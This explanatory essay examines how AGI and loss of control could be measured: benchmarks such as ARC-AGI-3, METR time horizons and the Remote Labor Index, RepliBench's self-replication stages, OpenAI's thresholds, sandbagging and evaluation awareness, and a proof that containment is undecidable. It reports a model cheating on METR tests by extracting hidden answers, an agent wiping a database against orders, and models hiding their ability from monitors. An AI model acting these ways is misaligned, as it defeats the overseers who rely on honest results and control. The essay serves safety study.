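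A model can win a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 moves while working from the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The next level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus 4.7 kept using this theory and never recovered. ARC Prize concludes that early progress in a game is a poor sign of comprehension, which supports giving later levels more weight.

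On 24 July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). It also finished five public games that no model had finished before. ARC Prize attributed the improvement to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize saw the model translate games into algebra and write its own equations for reflections.

The score rose about sixtyfold in four months, but Opus 5 doesn't necessarily learn sixty times as well as Opus 4.6. A system could score 30% by finishing every level in 1.8 times as many moves as a human, or by matching people on fewer than a third of the levels (weighted by importance) and failing the rest. ARC Prize later observed, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that frontier models tend towards the second pattern and play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. Much of the rise therefore probably came from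 understanding more games. A modest improvement in working out rules can raise the score on a game from zero to nearly full marks.

### What training data and harnesses add to a score

Contamination occurs when a model has trained on a test's questions, or on material very close to them. ARC Prize found signs of this on the older grid puzzles. ARC Prize gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers without mentioning ARC-AGI or any colours. The model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers.

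This shows that the model had been exposed to ARC-AGI material, but not that it had been exposed to the private answers. It may have done well without them. A developer can have a model generate similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results, millions of times over. The private puzzles would then be familiar to the model even though nobody had leaked them. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its first two tests, by accident or on purpose. Test designers therefore have to make the private questions different in kind from the public ones, as well as keep the answers secret.

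A harness can raise a score in a similar way, because its builders may put their own understanding of the test into it. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on yet another game the model scored zero with or without it. The model could evidently see the grid and operate the controls, and much of the strategy in the game where it succeeded had come from people. ARC Prize also released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human moves. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) cites other harnesses that do well on the public games. ARC Prize leaves public-game scores off its official leaderboard.

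Some harness features contain no knowledge of the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each move. OpenAI then ran it with two settings from its API, one that kept the reasoning and one that summarised older material instead of cutting it off. The score rose to 38.3%, above Opus 5's, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet replied that harnesses made for the benchmark are not allowed, but general settings available to every customer are fair if the developer reports the settings and the cost.

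His distinction seems right for deciding whether a system is AGI, since the people it is compared with can remember what they were thinking a moment ago. A standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies, since each company might otherwise pick settings that favor its own models. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep.

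### Measuring a task by how long it takes a person

People usually finish or abandon an ARC-AGI-3 game within minutes, but a project at work may take weeks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task a system can complete and calls this the system's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

METR begins with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do them as quickly as they can. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. When METR has no reliable times for a task, it estimates the length instead. It then has the AI system try each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

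p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the system's 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β (beta) sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

A 12-hour horizon measures how hard a task the system can do, not how long the system works, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. METR has in mind something more like fixing a complicated program, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous ones.

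The human times also come from people who are new to the project. Someone who already knows the software might finish a two-hour task much sooner, so a system with a two-hour horizon is closer to a new freelancer than to an experienced employee. METR expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

### Twelve hours or seventy minutes

Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate. For 80% it is

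80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For an average model in METR's original study, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, going by the slope that METR gives in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.6. METR put its 50% horizon at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at a little over an hour, which fits a β of about 0.6. With that value, the formula gives:

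| Success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 71 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds |

The last row is an extrapolation. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons comes from the shape of the curve. In a note on its own method, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the curve unusually flat, and without them it could drop more steeply. Other reasonable curves also bring the two horizons closer together.

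The success rate a user should require depends on how serious a failure would be. A programmer who can quickly check the result may accept a system that succeeds half the time, especially if she learns which tasks it can do. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that lets an agent pay its suppliers unsupervised would want a success rate far above 80%.

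People fail at long tasks too, and METR leaves their failed attempts out when it calculates a task's length. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes comparing a system's success rate with people's on tasks of the same length. If half of skilled people fail a two-day task, it would be odd to require an 80% success rate from a machine before calling it human-level. METR has been wary of its figures for human success because its participants had little incentive to persist with long tasks. Comparing systems with people suits a definition of AGI better than a fixed percentage does, but it would need better human data.

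### Too few long tasks

METR (2026) reported that 31 of the 228 tasks in its January update would take a person eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. METR estimates that 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at eight hours could easily take two hours or thirty-two. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated, since the highest values in noisy data are often high partly by chance.

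A few tasks can therefore change a result a great deal. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and when METR left them out, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from almost 12 hours to just over 7. The difference came almost entirely from a few tasks in AI research, which the model does well elsewhere. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks matter. Training on the public tasks could also produce such a drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

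The problem predates Opus 4.6. In March 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 59 minutes, even though the model succeeded at about 60% of tasks that take one to two hours. *How to game the METR plot* attributes this to the model failing every task of two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve. It objects to drawing large conclusions about AGI forecasts from just 14 samples.

METR now warns that any horizon above 16 hours is unreliable, and none of its tasks is longer than 30 hours. Its briefing *AGI* uses the term to mean AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that last months. METR's tasks are too short to show that a system meets that definition.

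### When the system cheats

GPT-5.6 Sol gave METR a different problem. In some tasks, the model exploited faults in the test or broke its rules instead of doing the work. It hid code in its practice submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark it, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR (2026) caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested on the same harness. The horizon depends on what METR does with those attempts:

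| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

METR usually counts an attempt as a failure if the model cheats, which makes sense for a customer who wanted the work done properly. This may understate what the model can do, because it might have been able to complete the task without cheating. Counting these attempts as successes credits the model with work it never did. When METR left them out, it had no data on several of the longest tasks, and the upper limit of the interval rose to more than a year of continuous time.

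The cheating is also a propensity, and METR thinks the wording of the prompt and the task can affect how often it happens. Repairing the faulty tasks and running them again could separate it from ability, though a model that recognises a test might look for new faults. METR instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

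### Tests of paid work

OpenAI's charter requires an AGI to outperform people at "most economically valuable work", and neither games nor software tasks cover most of that. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) to test paid work more directly. It contains 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis and video animation. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each.

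An AI agent attempts each project from start to finish. According to The Decoder, human evaluators then compare the result with a paid professional's work, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good. The best agent managed 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. In a 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. (The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of about one project.) The newer models also had better harnesses, which may account for part of the rise.

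GDPval, a test by OpenAI, uses shorter assignments from a wide range of occupations, such as writing a report or preparing a spreadsheet. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version, on which Claude Opus 5 reached an Elo rating of 1861, over 100 points above Fable 5, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* (2026). In chess, where Elo ratings originated, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. The ratings here rank models against each other, so we can't tell from the rating alone whether Opus 5 beats a professional.

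Scores can be much higher on other selections of work. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 tasks from 55 sub-industries, with results that an examiner can verify. The leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9% of them, only three tasks more than the models tied for second. A single figure for how much work AI can do should therefore come with a description of the work tested.

On these tests, a low score is stronger evidence that a system doesn't meet the charter's definition than a high score is that it does. An agent that falls short of a professional on 84% of freelance projects is unlikely to outperform people at most paid work, though it might do better at office work than at architecture or animation. But an agent that passed 90% would still have done only projects that someone else had chosen and specified. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), Brand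 and Burnham expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on the Remote Labor Index and GDPval rise, but they consider the tasks too self-contained for high scores to show that AI could take over whole professions.

Todd reads the charter as requiring that, for almost any job, an employer would rather hire an AI than a person. His reading goes further than the charter's "most", but it includes skills the tests leave out, such as finding out what a client really wants or remembering what went wrong last year. "Most" is also ambiguous, because an agent could complete most of the projects but earn less than half of the money if it failed the best-paid ones.

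### Tests that run out before anyone agrees on the label

A test is saturated when the best systems get nearly full marks, so it can no longer show which of them is better. ARC-AGI-1 stayed difficult from 2019 to 2024. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and Opus 5 scored 90.4% on it sixteen months later. Less than six months after ARC-AGI-3 came out, GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on it with one of the two harnesses. METR is also running short of tasks that the latest models cannot do.

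Critics often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts each time a machine passes a test. Chollet's answer in 2019 was that skill at a particular task never demonstrated intelligence, unless the task was to learn new skills across a broad range. This answer works well for chess but less well for ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize designed to test the learning of new skills. ARC Prize can still reply that the test's range is narrow, since every game has fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most of life. On that view, a perfect score is better evidence of general intelligence than a victory at chess, but still some way from sufficient.

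A saturated test can still show that a system is not AGI. If a new model cannot learn simple games that members of the public finish in ten minutes, it does not match people across most cognitive tasks, however well it does on other tests. It is harder to find a test that could show that a system is AGI. ARC Prize said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not have to change its standard when Astra came close to one. Two companies with an AGI clause in their contract would need to agree in advance on a result that they would both accept as sufficient.

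## Testing whether a system could act beyond human control

The two companies could also agree on a result that shows whether a system could keep going without people, or against their wishes, rather than how well it does people's work. Whether it could keep going is a question about ability, so examiners can in principle answer it before anyone loses control.

The ability to operate without people is different from the ability to overpower them. An automatic lighthouse runs for months without a keeper, but anyone with the key can switch it off. A hijacker can take over a ship and still need the crew to sail it.

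### Three versions of doing without people

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from self-sustaining AI, which must run indefinitely, gather resources and defend itself, but can rely on people for some things. A system that could protect itself, earned money online and paid for servers that people own and repair could qualify.

In a post on X reproduced by the news site Coinlive, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, defines AGI as AI that could carry on civilisation by itself if every human suddenly disappeared and it had robot bodies to use. He admits that this is very hard to measure, but thinks it captures the distinction many people have in mind between AGI and today's AI, which is a tool that always needs human input. For superintelligence, he requires that people no longer add anything useful to the work, as is now true of chess.

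Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, tries to avoid the term AGI. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), she proposes watching instead for a "self-sufficient AI population", meaning a set of AI systems together with the chips, power stations, factories, mines and robots that keep them running. The population is self-sufficient if the AIs could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely after the sudden death of every human.

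Suppose a laboratory has an AI that could operate every mine, chip factory and power station on Earth, but the world has only a few thousand robots. The AI may meet Buterin's definition, because he assumes it has the robot bodies it needs, but it does not meet Cotra's, because she counts only machinery that companies have built and handed over to AI. The system that rents servers meets neither definition, because it would stop running soon after the power went out. AIs that maintained only their own chips and power supply would meet Cotra's definition but perhaps not Buterin's, which requires AIs to maintain a whole civilisation.

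Cotra's milestone is therefore partly an outcome. Morris and colleagues would presumably consider this a flaw in a definition of AGI, because they would judge AI by its potential. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that it is an advantage in a forecast. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their work within a couple of years of AI becoming able to do it, because automation would be faster and cheaper. Anyone who expects a much longer delay has an important disagreement with her about the future, which her milestone makes explicit.

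### Why Cotra chose this milestone, and when she expects it

Cotra's first reason is that words like "virtually all" and "cognitive tasks" hide disagreement. When some commentators called Claude Opus 4.5 AGI, she disagreed, partly because it could not yet run a profitable vending machine, but she did not find the dispute very interesting. People who say AGI has already arrived may still think it crazy to expect AIs to survive and multiply for centuries without humans. Forecasts about AI self-sufficiency reveal this disagreement.

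Her second reason is that if AIs killed everyone before they could maintain their own power supply, they would soon stop running too. AIs would therefore have to become self-sufficient before causing human extinction, unless they made a mistake or did not care about surviving.

Cotra concedes that AIs could take over the world before they became self-sufficient. They might control everything that matters while people still did essential physical jobs for them, and they might reach self-sufficiency partly by tricking or forcing people into building what they needed. The milestone could therefore come too late to serve as a warning, and she warns developers not to wait for a self-sufficient population before putting safeguards in place. She considered forecasting when AIs could take over if they worked together, which is closer to what she fears, but found it too unclear what would count as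 a takeover.

In January 2026, Cotra thought that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gave a median of 50 years when he and Cotra compared forecasts in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. He put the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10%, and the chance of it never happening at 10% or 20%.

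Lee's main doubt is about robots. They still struggle to pick things up without crushing them, and a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week will not replace a worker whose body heals itself and lasts for decades. He also thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because some of the knowledge required has never been written down.

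Cotra thinks robots' "brains" hold them back more than their bodies do. She expects companies to train AI on chip workers' unwritten knowledge because it would be profitable, and expects later systems to be better at working things out by trial and error. She also thinks it possible that very intelligent AIs could do without humanoid robots by directing laboratory research that leads to tiny self-copying machines. Lee thinks such machines might take decades to develop.

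Much of this disagreement is about hardware. According to Cotra, Lee has said he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. If a contract defined AGI as self-sufficient AI, the date AGI arrived could depend on the price of robot hands. AGI is supposed to be about cognitive ability, so self-sufficiency is a poor definition of it, though it may still be worth forecasting.

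### How many people AI still needs

Self-sufficiency is the end of a long process, and Cotra suggests measuring the earlier stages by counting the people AI systems still depend on. She guesses that today's systems need tens of millions. If the number fell to a few thousand or a few hundred, AIs might be able to keep going with the help of people who had been bribed, coerced or persuaded.

Lee doubts that thousands of people would be enough to keep AI's supply chain running. If AI needs a mineral from Chile and robots can do 99% of the work at the mine, somebody still has to be there to do the rest. Such jobs in mining, logging and cable repair add up to a large number of people, though he isn't sure how large. Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track how many people it needs over time. This seems more useful to a government than waiting for that number to reach zero.

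In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, she breaks the process down differently, by asking what would happen to an industry's output if all the people stopped work. Suppose the industry produces 100 units a year when people and AIs work together, *a* units with AIs alone and *h* units with people alone. Her three milestones then come to this:

| Milestone | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | *a* is above 0 | AIs can just about keep the work going alone |
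| Parity | *a* is above *h* | Removing the AIs would do more damage than removing the people |
| Supremacy | *a* is above 100 | The people are getting in the way |

In farming, *h* is probably below 10, because harvests would collapse if people had to give up tractors and return to medieval methods. But *a* is 0, because tractors do nothing without people. Machines can therefore be extremely valuable even when they are far from able to work alone, so the share of a company's code that AI writes doesn't by itself show how close AI is to working without people.

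Cotra applies the milestones to AI research and to AI production, which includes everything from mines to data centres. She thinks AI is close to adequacy in research and would not be very surprised if it had already reached it. She expects parity perhaps a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year. But her best guess is that a laboratory run only by today's agents would get badly stuck and stop making progress within weeks.

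Nobody is likely to notice when AI reaches adequacy in research, because no company would hand its research over to AIs that could barely do it. But a laboratory could test this on a small scale by giving a group of agents a research project and keeping people out of it for two months. If Cotra is right about current agents, the project would fail well before the two months were over.

People could still be in control even after AIs achieved supremacy in production. Cotra says that AIs at that stage could easily take over the world if they wanted to, but none of her milestones measures whether they would want to.

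### Tests of self-replication

A system that could copy itself to computers its owners don't control would be hard to shut down, because the owners would have to find every copy. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a set of 20 evaluations called RepliBench for the skills this would take. They cover four stages:

1. obtaining the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained program;
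2. obtaining computing power;
3. getting a copy running on the new machines;
4. keeping it running there.

One task is to pass the identity checks that a financial service requires, and another is to buy computing power from a cloud provider.

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time on the same 11. The best models did well at getting money and computing power but struggled to set up a copy of themselves on new machines and keep it running.

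A system with a 60% success rate on separate skills could have a much lower chance of escape, because a real attempt would need all the stages to work in sequence. If there were four stages, each with an independent 60% chance of success, the chance of completing all four would be 0.6⁴, or about 13%. The weakest stages affect this result most. With 90% on each of the first two stages and 30% on each of the last two, the average is still 60%, but the chance of completing all four falls to about 7%. These figures would be higher for a system that could retry after a failure and lower for one that had to avoid notice.

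AISI's tasks are also simplified versions of real ones, and it thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. In May 2026, Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* reported a laboratory demonstration by Palisade Research in which models copied themselves to other computers, but those computers were vulnerable. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using such agents than about AI getting out of control.

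AISI describes self-replication as a model making copies of itself without being explicitly instructed to. This definition covers a tendency as well as an ability, but RepliBench measures only the ability. AISI says that even a perfect score would not show that a model could copy itself in the real world or that it would try to. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the institute had no evidence so far of models spontaneously attempting to replicate.

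### What the companies' thresholds measure

Some AI companies publish how capable a model must be before they add safeguards or stop development. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI must have strong enough safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the "High" level, and even during development if the model reaches "Critical". OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards would be enough at the Critical level for cyberattacks and AI research, so it promised to halt further development of any model that reached that level in either area until it had.

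The table shows the parts that bear most on human control, and whether each names an ability, a tendency or an outcome.

| Category | What the model would have to do | What this names |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, High | Automate whole attacks on fairly well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Ability |
| Cyber, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal | Ability |
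| AI research, High | Help as much as if every OpenAI researcher had gained a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Outcome |
| AI research, Critical | Be a superhuman research scientist, or cause a new generation of models to arrive in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running | Ability or outcome |
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions, enough to cause a High-level harm, without human direction | Ability |
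| Autonomous replication | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, gather resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm | Ability |
| Sandbagging | Perform so differently on tests and in real use that the tests are invalid | Ability and tendency |
| Undermining safeguards | Act against the safeguards placed on it, for example by deceiving people | Ability and tendency |

The last four are "research categories", which OpenAI studies but has not set High and Critical levels for. They are the closest to what people mean by loss of control. OpenAI says it has not yet worked out well enough how autonomy and replication could cause severe harm, and it sets levels only for risks it can measure. That is reasonable, but it means the firmest rules apply to hacking and research skill, which are indirect signs that a model could escape control.

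OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with laws in California and the EU, does include levels for loss of control. It defines this risk as arising when people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which is close to the everyday meaning. The three tiers, however, describe what the model can do:

- **Tier 1.** The model completes complicated tasks but falls short of human experts. It can deceive people only in narrow situations where someone prompts it to.
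- **Tier 2.** It is about as good as a human expert at long, complex tasks. It can also reliably avoid detection under a variety of tests, including tests that read the reasoning it writes out before answering.
- **Tier 3.** It is better than the best experts at most complex projects and works alone for long periods. It is also stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control.

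OpenAI calls most of this exploratory and expects it to change. Each tier combines skill at work with skill at deception, so a model that was mediocre at most jobs but extremely good at avoiding detection would fit none of the three. Tier 3 also has the usual weakness of a label based on control, since OpenAI could move a model out of it by developing a better monitor.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, argues that OpenAI's threshold for AI research, a fivefold speed-up lasting several months, would be reached too late, because about three years' worth of progress could happen first. That much progress would take about seven months at five times the normal pace. According to the post, Anthropic used a twofold speed-up as its threshold. The post also objects that OpenAI does not define a generation of models, and that no outside evaluator checked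 this category for GPT-5.5.

The complaint about lateness applies only to the half of the threshold that depends on a speed-up in progress. A model could also reach the Critical level by being a superhuman research scientist, which OpenAI includes as an early indicator. But the framework does not say how to recognise such a model, so in practice the company might still wait for the speed-up. The other complaints seem right. Faster progress has many causes, including more staff and more chips, and a company that judges its own progress has an incentive to credit the staff and chips instead of the model.

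The post instead suggests stopping when a model's 50% time horizon on METR's tasks passes two months, as judged by an independent body. This criterion is based on an ability and takes the decision away from the company. But two months of work is about ten times as long as METR's longest task, so nobody could currently tell whether a model had passed the threshold.

### When the system recognises the test

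According to OpenAI's newer framework, some of its tests can help show that a model hasn't reached a threshold, but a model can pass them without having reached it. This makes sense for tests that are easier than real life, just as being able to swim a length of a pool is necessary but not sufficient for swimming the English Channel.

A failed test is evidence that a system cannot act beyond human control only if the system was trying to pass. It may instead have been sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. A system able to evade human control may also be able to recognise a test of that ability, and it might have a reason to fail.

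Suppose examiners think there is a 20% chance that a system could break out of a mock prison. A system with the ability would succeed 90% of the time if it tried, and one without it would always fail. The system fails. What the examiners should now believe depends on how likely an able system was to hold back:

| Chance that an able system would hold back | Chance that this system is able, after it fails |
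|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 100% | 20% |

In the last row, the testers learn nothing from the result. Repeating the test would not help, because a system that always holds back would fail every time. The test is therefore least useful for the systems that most need testing, those able to escape and inclined to hide it. A success would still prove that the system could escape that particular confinement.

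Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is an even bigger problem for tests of how a model usually behaves than for tests of what it can do. It distorts an ability test only if the model has some reason to hide its ability, but it can distort a test of usual behavior whenever the model acts differently under testing, whatever the reason. Similarly, drivers slow down when they see a parked police car, so their speed near it doesn't show how fast they normally drive.

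AISI reports that models can sometimes tell a test from real use, and that some can deliberately underperform on dangerous tasks when told to, without doing worse on harmless ones. It also used an automatic monitor to search over 2,700 records of its past tests for models that underperformed without being told to. The monitor found no model reasoning about an intention to underperform, but in a few cases models noticed that they were being evaluated and acted differently.

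This is mildly reassuring about the models AISI had tested by 2025, but the institute acknowledges that it does not rule out underperformance that left no trace in their written reasoning. Researchers can also look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. When AISI tried this on small models, it worked well on both easy and hard tasks, but it was less accurate on a larger model doing a more complicated task. Deliberate failures can look much like accidental ones, which are more common on hard tasks.

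Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, testers can respond to sandbagging by looking for a method that brings out the model's full ability, or by assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model could do if it tried. OpenAI has been similarly cautious when uncertain for other reasons, treating some models as having reached a threshold because it could not rule this out. After testing a model newer than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber skills.

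Assuming that a model has a capability until tests rule it out suits safety decisions but works badly for labels. If examiners called every model an AGI or a superintelligence whenever they couldn't rule it out, worse tests would lead them to label more models. A contract that used the label would need to specify which party is favored when the tests are inconclusive.

### The argument that no program can check for harm

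In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Manuel Alfonseca and five co-authors argue that no procedure could decide whether a superintelligence is safe to run, or even whether a machine is superintelligent. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2016 and in a journal in 2021.

The proof relies on the halting problem, the task of working out whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed that no program can do this correctly for every program and every input. If someone had written such a checker, you could write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. If the answer is "stops", the contrary program runs forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", it stops. When the contrary program is given its own text, the checker's answer is wrong either way.

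Alfonseca and his co-authors extend this result from stopping to harm. Suppose that a harm checker existed, a program that could always tell whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run T on I, cut off from the outside world.
2. Do something that harms people.

The first step, running T on input I, is harmless because T cannot affect the outside world. The new program reaches the second step, which harms people, if and only if T stops. The harm checker would therefore also determine whether T stops on I, for every T and I. No program can do that, so the harm checker cannot exist.

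For example, T could search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two prime numbers, and stop if it finds one. Most mathematicians believe there is no such number, but nobody has managed to prove it in nearly 300 years. The checker would have to settle this question to decide whether the two-step program was dangerous.

In the last step, Alfonseca and his co-authors assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. Those programs include the two-step programs, so they conclude that nobody can compute whether the machine will do harm. They define containment as stopping the machine when it would do harm and letting it run otherwise, which would require the harm checker.

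They add that, by Rice's theorem, deciding whether a machine is superintelligent is the same kind of problem. Majumdar also uses this theorem in "The Relativity of AGI".

### What the proof leaves open

The proof is sound, but it doesn't depend on intelligence. An ordinary laptop can also run any program, if we ignore memory limits, so the same argument shows that nobody can write a perfect harm checker for laptops. People are still comfortable using them. Alfonseca and his colleagues make much the same point about smartphones, but they argue that this practical confidence may not carry over to a superintelligence, which could adapt in ways that are hard to predict. That is a fair worry about how a superintelligence might behave, but the theorem gives no further support for it.

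A second gap is in the proof's definition of containment, which requires a guard to stop every harmful run and allow every harmless one. A guard that stops every harmful run can exist if it may also stop some harmless ones. The simplest such guard never lets anything run, which is safe but useless. A better one would allow only programs that someone had proved harmless, though it would still block many others that would have done no damage. The proof does not show how much useful work such a guard would have to block.

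Most importantly, the theorem is about all programs at once. *On Controllability of AI*, which itself argues that people could not control a superintelligence, points out that Alfonseca and his co-authors prove their result only for arbitrary programs. People can see without a general theory that a program that prints "hello" and then ends will stop. Undecidability cannot apply to a single case, such as whether one particular system will harm people in one particular situation, because either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer. The difficulty is finding out which one does, and that requires evidence about the system.

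The paper's example, the "busy beaver", shows how much people can learn about particular programs. A busy beaver is a very simple program that writes the most symbols of all programs of its size that eventually stop. No general method can identify busy beavers. When Alfonseca and his colleagues wrote the paper, the record among programs with five internal states was 4,098 symbols, written in 47,176,870 steps, and mathematicians had not settled whether about 40 others ever stopped. In 2024, a group of volunteers called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that no five-state program beats the record. They settled the remaining programs, a few of them one at a time, although the general problem remains unsolvable.

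Alfonseca and his co-authors anticipate part of this reply. They accept that engineers can prove some programs correct, such as those that schedule trains, but say that this works only for restricted kinds of program and input. They say a superintelligence would take in the state of the world through powerful sensors and be written in a language that can express any program. The language matters less than they suggest, because people write simple programs that can be understood in such languages every day. The point about the world is stronger, because nobody can list every situation that a superintelligence might meet or write down exactly what counts as harm.

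Another weakness of the claim about recognising superintelligence is that Rice's theorem covers only the results a program produces, not how long it takes to produce them. Two programs could give the same brilliant answers, one in a second and the other in a billion years. Only the first would interest someone looking for a superintelligence, but they count as the same under Rice's theorem. Once examiners set a time limit, they can in principle run the system and see what it does, as they could with Majumdar's definition of AGI.

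Neither proof nor exhaustive testing is realistic for today's large models. Nobody can yet interpret the billions of numbers produced by training well enough to prove how a model will behave in an open-ended situation, so examiners have to rely on samples of its behaviour. Unlike a program that schedules trains, a model might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

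## Judging whether control has been lost

By the summer of 2026, AI agents had broken into the systems of several companies and a government agency, although nobody had meant them to, so people had real incidents to judge as well as tests. Judging these incidents doesn't require predicting what a system could do, but it does require deciding whether what happened was a loss of control. The answer depends on which of the main published definitions is used.

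### Definitions with high and low bars

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and many other experts, defines loss of control narrowly, as a hypothetical future in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, point out that this leaves it unclear whether control has been lost when people could regain it, but only at enormous cost. The 2026 edition of the safety report includes that case. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes the new definition, in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and adopts it because it singles out catastrophes.

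The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets a much lower bar. It covers people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The full entry, reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), also lists possible causes, such as deception and self-replication, but doesn't require the loss to last or be hard to reverse. Because of the word "or", a model that people can shut down but cannot reliably direct would count as a loss of control.

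Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research think such losses have arguably happened already. One of their examples is a coding agent that wiped a company's database after people had told it to change nothing. The company could still switch the agent off, so the case does not come close to meeting the safety report's definition.

If the bar is very low, an official learns almost nothing from hearing that control has been lost. An AI policy specialist interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) said that loss of control covers a "very wide spectrum", and the paper notes that a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails is technically an example. *Signals in the Noise* also cites a definition from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, that sets the bar somewhere in between. Under this definition, people have lost control when they can no longer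 prevent or limit unwanted outcomes, or return the system to an earlier safe state. The institute adds warning levels from 0 to 5.

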